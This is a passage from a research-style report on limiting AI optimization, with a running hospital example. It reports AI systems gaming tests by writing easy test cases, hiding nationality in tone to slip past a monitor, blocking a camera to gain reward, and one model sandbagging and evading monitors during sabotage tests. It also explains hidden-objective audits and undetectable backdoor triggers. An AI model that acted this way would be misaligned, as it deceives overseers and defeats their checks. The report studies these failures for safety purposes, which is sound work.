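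A robotics experiment gave a less dramatic result. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy propose up to 75 short action sequences and used a physics simulator to score them and pick one. They also tested flawed versions of the simulator, with deliberate errors such as noise of about 10 cm in object positions. Across 60 simulated tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of episodes completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% with the flawed simulators and to 49.8% with the accurate one. The share with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the flawed simulators and to 4.5% with the accurate one.

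A flawed scorer was still slightly better than none on average, but there were some large failures. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, violations rose from 10% to 18% as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because it showed the effect strongly.

They also tested a rule that rejects every action the flawed simulator predicts to be unsafe. With noisy object positions, the number of unsafe actions it let through rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. No filter that relies on the same simulator can catch these actions, because the simulator predicts they are safe. Some of the increase may come from how decisions were counted. The count excluded decisions where no candidate looked safe, which become rarer with more candidates.

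The increase was about 1.7-fold, although the number of candidates grew fifteenfold. A worst-case limit allows for a scorer that ranks every harmful option at the top, and this simulator's errors were far less severe.

Choosing randomly with a preference for high scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring option, helped modestly. With a simulated arm that responded too weakly, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. The best setting differed between types of error, so a designer would have to know roughly how the scorer fails.

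### Training on the selected plans

Drawing 16 plans for every request takes a lot of compute, so developers often train a new sampler to reproduce the selected outputs directly, which is called distillation. Beirami and colleagues cite several methods for this besides the one used for Llama 2. A reader who replied to Jermyn suggested distillation as a way to avoid the compute a quantilizer needs.

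If the new sampler reproduces best-of-4 exactly after one round, no plan is more than four times as likely as before. This limit grows with each round, because choosing the best of four plans that are each the best of four is the same as choosing the best of 16. Ten rounds therefore amount to choosing the best of 4¹⁰, or about a million, of the original sampler's plans.

The table shows what happens if the hospital's harmful plans always score highest.

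| Rounds of best-of-4 and retraining | Equivalent n from the original sampler | Harmful share of the new sampler's plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.16% |
| 4 | 256 | 2.5% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 34% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | almost 100% |

Each round looks mild to an auditor who compares it only with the round before. By the tenth round, the KL divergence from the original sampler can reach 12.9 nats, which is between the two budgets that Cohen and colleagues gave their silent teachers. A plan that the original sampler produced once in a billion draws could then appear once in 1,000.

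These figures assume perfect copying. A real network trained on selected plans also learns patterns from them, and may write plans that no earlier sampler would have written. If the selected plans turn off more and more equipment, the next sampler may turn off more than any of them did, and the millionfold limit would then no longer hold.

Mixing the managers' own plans back into the training data can help. Suppose a share a of each round's data consists of best-of-4 selections and the rest comes from the managers. If the current sampler makes no plan more than r times as likely as the managers do, the next one makes none more than

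(1 − a) + 4ar

times as likely, again with perfect copying. With half the data selected, this still roughly doubles each round and passes 1,500 after ten. With a fifth selected, it never exceeds 4, however many rounds there are, because 0.8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4. Running best-of-4 on the final sampler would then give a total factor of at most 16. The price is that repeated training can't improve the plans much either, since most of what each new sampler learns is still what managers would have written.

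## Inspecting or restricting the learned components

Neither the loop's code nor the managers' records can establish the sampler's rate of harm, so several groups of researchers have tried to extend the proof to the networks. Some restrict what a network does, or what its training rewards, so that a dangerous search would have no effect or would not be rewarded. Others try to work out what a trained network computes.

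### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

In an aspiration-based agent, a learned world model predicts the results of each action, and a separate algorithm chooses which action to take. The designers write this algorithm by hand instead of letting it emerge from training, because they want to know its properties in advance and, if possible, prove them. The agent must make the expected score equal a target, called an aspiration, rather than make the score as high as possible.

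For a single choice, the agent takes one option with a prediction at or below the target and another at or above it, then randomizes between them. It picks the higher option with probability

(target − lower prediction) / (higher prediction − lower prediction).

If the hospital wants an expected saving of 5% and the two plans have predicted savings of 2% and 8%, the agent picks each plan half the time. In a longer task, the agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from every state. After each step, it rescales the rest of the target to fit the new range. A proof that works backward from the last step shows that the expected total will equal the target if the target was within the initial range and the world model is correct.

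Hitting an average is a weak form of mildness, though. The agent could also randomize between doing nothing and shutting off the isolation ward's ventilation, which is predicted to save, say, 40%. If it shut off the ventilation with probability 1/8, the average predicted saving would be exactly 5%. The designers give a similar example, in which an agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial climate randomizes between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

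They address this by adding safety criteria. Usually only a few plans reach the maximum, but many hit a moderate target, so the algorithm can choose among those by how much each plan changes the world or how much power it gives the agent. Only these criteria can protect against the ventilation plan, and the world model has to predict how each plan scores on them.

The design doesn't stop the world model from searching. If it had an objective of its own, it could steer the agent by biasing its forecasts, for example by predicting that the ventilation plan would save 5% with no side effects. The written algorithm also contains a strong search, because finding the top of the range requires calculating what a maximizer would achieve. The agent doesn't have to carry out the maximizer's plan, but the calculation will find any action that the world model badly overrates. The agent may then accept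 a target that no real plan can meet.

### A predictor that gains nothing from its answers

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose Scientist AI, a system that only answers questions. One part generates causal theories to explain the data. The other estimates the probability that a candidate answer to a question is right. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and its only actions would be to state probabilities. It would also keep no memory from one question to the next.

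A separate program could use these probabilities to block dangerous actions. For the hospital, the predictor would estimate the chance that each plan harms a patient, and a written rule would discard every plan whose estimate is above a fixed level.

Bengio and colleagues discuss several ways such a system might still become an agent. A user could keep asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, then carry out the answers. A predictor rewarded in training for long-run accuracy could do well by making the world more predictable. They therefore propose training it on a fixed dataset, with no feedback from the world, and asking it about hypothetical situations in which its answer has no effect.

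Bengio and colleagues also consider theories that explain the data well but contain a hidden agenda. Longer theories start with less weight, as in Cohen and colleagues' Bayesian imitator, so an agenda that takes 10 bits to describe reduces a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. That isn't much protection for the hospital, since 1 in 1,024 is about ten times the rate of harm it will accept from its sampler. More data may not help, because such a theory can predict perfectly until the day its agenda takes effect. Bengio and colleagues expect that an elaborate agenda would take many more than 10 bits to describe.

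A newer paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), contains a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It sorts all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the correct Bayesian ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. Whatever band training ends in, the chance of a dangerous predictor there is at most C × R. Averaging over the bands gives

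P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The bound has the same form as the one for best-of-n. If, in each band, one predictor in a million is dangerous and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most 1 in 1,000. Training's extremely strong selection for low loss doesn't count toward C, because C compares only predictors with about the same loss.

The hard part is showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and few predictors would do that by chance. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They also argue that an inner optimizer, if the network contained one, would either show up in the system's explanations or have to keep up a difficult pattern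 of coordinated errors. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has measured C or R for a real network.

The bound also doesn't cover the hospital's main worry, that a single mistaken prediction can let the ventilation plan through. The paper excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes from its scope, along with misuse and the safety of agents that use the predictor. There is no finished system to test yet. The method requires a step that labels each item of training data as either an established fact or something somebody said, but the paper only states what this step must achieve and gives no algorithm.

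A predictor of this kind would almost certainly search. Its design includes a component that proposes explanations and averages over them, and forecasting a skilled planner's actions probably requires something like planning. The safety argument concerns the purpose of the search, so it doesn't limit the search's strength. The surrounding program can also add selection. If it used an honest predictor to score a million plans and took the one with the highest expected saving, the whole system would be a hard optimizer with an unusually good scorer.

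### Training that rewards only the next step

Another way to restrict a network is to change what it learns from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to take actions that lead to high rewards later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains the system on each step separately. The reward for a step is the immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer gives this score without seeing what the action leads to.

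Suppose the hospital's assistant chooses an electricity meter in January and an energy plan in February, and is rewarded for the savings the meter records. Ordinary reinforcement learning could teach it to choose a meter that doesn't record the laundry's electricity use, because that raises February's reward. MONA bases the reward for choosing the meter only on January's reward and the managers' opinion of the meter.

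Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive at each step to control all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the current reward and the approval score.

The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very easy tests. That model earned high rewards, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

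In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality in the rewrite. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor rarely penalized it. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, this model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

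The third setting was a small grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 points for each step, and a camera ended the episode once it detected a box going in. The agent could push both boxes in by blocking the camera with one of them. If pushing in one box without blocking the camera takes 10 steps, the agent scores 0.90. If blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 25 steps, it scores 1.75. An agent that optimized over enough steps found the blocking strategy, while one that optimized a single step at a time did not.

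The protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval score. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each application, and the result served as the approval score. The model soon learned to influence the copy through its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again.

MONA also gives up some performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's games against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, which they consider too weak to need it.

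A MONA agent isn't mild in this report's sense, because its training still maximizes a score at every step. That score includes the managers' approval, and optimizing hard for approval will find plans that look better to managers than they are. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. It also doesn't guarantee that the trained network won't plan ahead, since it only removes the reward for doing so. For example, language models trained to predict one word at a time can plan a rhyme before the line begins.

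### Audits for hidden objectives

If restrictions can't rule out an inner optimizer, an auditor might still find one. Marks and colleagues tried this in 2025 with a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger sample than a single model. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviors, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret loyalty to a particular country, that the model doesn't disclose when asked directly. An automated investigator examines each model with a set of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the target, which is closer to testing than to inspecting the network.

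Success varied greatly with how the researchers implanted the behavior. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and training the models better not to confess made the audit harder still.

This variation matters when an auditor finds nothing. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its sampler has a dangerous hidden objective, and the audit would find such an objective 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The chance that an objective exists and the audit misses it is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. After a clean audit, the probability that the sampler has one is therefore

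0.02 / (0.02 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

If the audit finds only 30% of hidden objectives, the probability is still about 7.2%. The hospital can measure the detection rate only on models with implanted objectives. An objective that arose by itself during training might be easier or harder to find than any of them.

### Proofs about a very small network

A stronger kind of inspection would produce a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

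The researchers first worked out how the networks do this. Each network has a single attention layer, which sets the weight of each of the four numbers. When a number increases by 1, its weight grows by a factor of about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight. The network then copies the number with the most weight.

A proof can use this explanation to avoid checking every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program calculates a worst-case bound on performance from the network's parameters and an explanation. The bound must allow for the most damage that anything missing from the explanation could do.

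| Method of proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the network's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less calculation than the first and still gives a useful limit. The third gives a much weaker one, and removing one of its refinements lowers the limit to 34.9%. The networks contain small, noise-like irregularities that mostly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues could not prove this, so the proof has to assume that the irregularities add up in the worst possible way. Small errors can grow quickly from one part of a network to the next, which is a serious obstacle for networks with many layers.

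The hospital's sampler is far beyond this method. Even the 151 small networks get about 8 inputs in 10,000 wrong on average, while the hospital wants at most one harmful plan in 10,000. Running the sampler on every input is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-word requests. The proof would also require a formal definition of a harmful plan, which is much harder to write than a definition of "the largest of four numbers" because nobody can list every way an energy plan could hurt a patient.

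### Monitoring written reasoning

If a model reasons in writing, an auditor can read that text instead of examining the network's internals. This is the most practical form of inspection, and companies already rely on it. An auditor of the hospital's sampler could read its reasoning to see how many plans it compared, and could stop the sampler if it began to discuss shutting off the ventilation.

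Researchers have known for some time that this might not last. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* mentions a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called monitoring valuable but "fragile". Monitoring can fail as it did in the loan experiment, where the monitor saw everything the model wrote and the model still passed on the nationality. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because whatever survives is harder to detect.

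In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines monitorability as how far the written reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Astra is also better at controlling its written reasoning. The news site Forkast reports that it scored 60.9% on that measure, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

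OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. So Astra seems to behave better by most of OpenAI's measures, but its written reasoning has become weaker evidence that it does. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

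If the sampler compares 1,000 plans but writes down only 20, an auditor who certifies mildness by counting the written plans will record about 4.3 bits of selection instead of 10. Counting written plans can therefore understate selection. As we saw earlier, it can also overstate selection when the model ignores most of the written plans.

OpenAI's Astra model uses looped transformers, which pass their internal activity through the same layers several times, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). This weakens the argument that a transformer has too few sequential steps for a serious search. A network with 100 layers that loops eight times can take 800 sequential steps before it writes a word. The safety experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might follow it and take the technique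 further, until none of a model's reasoning is readable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group, urged the company to work toward an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

### What the theory rules out

Better tools will improve audits and monitoring, but some limits are mathematical. Rice's theorem implies that no program can always correctly decide whether any given program's output has a particular property, unless every program's output has it or none does.

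No checker can recognize every harmful program. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P and then prints the ventilation plan. The second program does harm if and only if P eventually stops. A checker that recognized every harmful program could therefore also determine which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

The theorem concerns arbitrary programs that may run forever. The hospital has one particular network, with limits on the length of its requests and its output. A checker could in principle run it on every request, but 10⁴⁷⁰ requests are too many to run in practice. A checker can also be useful without always reaching an answer. It might certify some networks and reject the rest, including many safe ones, as Gross and colleagues' less compute-intensive proofs would if someone required 99% accuracy.

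In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed getting around the theorem by building AI systems only from operations already proved safe and requiring every system to stop after a finite number of steps. This is possible because designers can choose which programs to write, so they don't have to judge arbitrary ones.

It is hard to find operations that remain safe when combined. A transformer consists largely of additions and multiplications, none of which is dangerous alone. In the earlier isolation ward example, the assistant shut down the ward in five steps that were each harmless. The proposal works only if the proof covers every permitted combination, and nobody has such a proof for a system that can write an energy plan. The requirement to stop is easier to meet, but it doesn't rule out strong optimization, because a search through a million plans also stops.

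Inspection becomes harder still if someone has tampered with the network. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how the person who trains a network can plant an undetectable backdoor that changes the network's behavior when a request contains a secret trigger. In one version, the trigger is a valid digital signature, a code normally used to prove who sent an electronic message. The network behaves normally unless a request contains a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. Testers without the key therefore have practically no chance of setting off the backdoor. If a random request has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, a trillion random tests would find the trigger with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁷.

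For certain simple kinds of network, they proved that studying the parameters and training data would not reveal the backdoor either. These results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard for computers to solve.

A hospital that buys its sampler from an untrusted supplier therefore can't rule out a backdoor by testing. But the result isn't evidence that ordinary training produces one. The 3/m rule still holds for requests like the tested ones, since a trigger would almost never appear in them by accident. The limit for best-of-16 holds even if the scorer has a backdoor.

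### Safety cases

Since no method is conclusive alone, developers may try to combine them in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, but the debate about how to write them for advanced AI is still new.

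The arguments so far establish little about how strongly a system optimizes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers a training method in which two AI systems debate the answer to a question and are rewarded according to a person's judgment of the debate, in the hope that they learn to be honest. If this works, optimization will have made the systems more honest, and the safety case doesn't require them to search weakly. Bengio and colleagues' bound doesn't require weak search either.

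OpenAI's overview of Astra combines evidence much as a formal safety case would, though it isn't one. It covers behavioral tests, monitoring in use, and stricter isolation during development. While preparing these protections, OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused until it could move them to environments that met a higher security standard. None of the overview's seven main points concerns how hard the model searches. Several compare its behavior with GPT-5.6 Sol's, but these comparisons can only show progress and don't set a limit.

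*AI Safety (2026)* recommends surrounding Scientist AI with independent checks, so that the system doesn't depend on the predictor alone. A hospital could build its case for best-of-16 similarly. The loop's code would support the factor of 16, tests of the sampler would support the figure of 1 in 10,000, and an audit would support the assumption that the sampler won't behave differently in use than in tests.

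A calculation shows which part of this case is weakest. After the clean audit in the earlier example, there was still a 2.2% chance that the sampler had a dangerous hidden objective. In the worst case, such a sampler does harm on every request. The overall chance of harm on a request is then at most

2.2% + 97.8% × 0.16% ≈ 2.3%.

Changing from best-of-16 to best-of-4 would lower the total risk only to about 2.2%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from doubt about the sampler. Further evidence about the sampler would reduce the risk much more. If a monitor had a 90% chance of exposing a hidden objective before it did any harm, even when the audit had missed it, the total would fall to about 0.4%.

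That figure assumes the audit and the monitor fail independently. A sampler that can hide its objective from an audit may also be able to keep it out of its written reasoning, and then the monitor would catch far fewer than 90% of the cases the audit missed. To justify the lower figure, the hospital would have to test the monitor on models that had passed the audit despite having a hidden objective.
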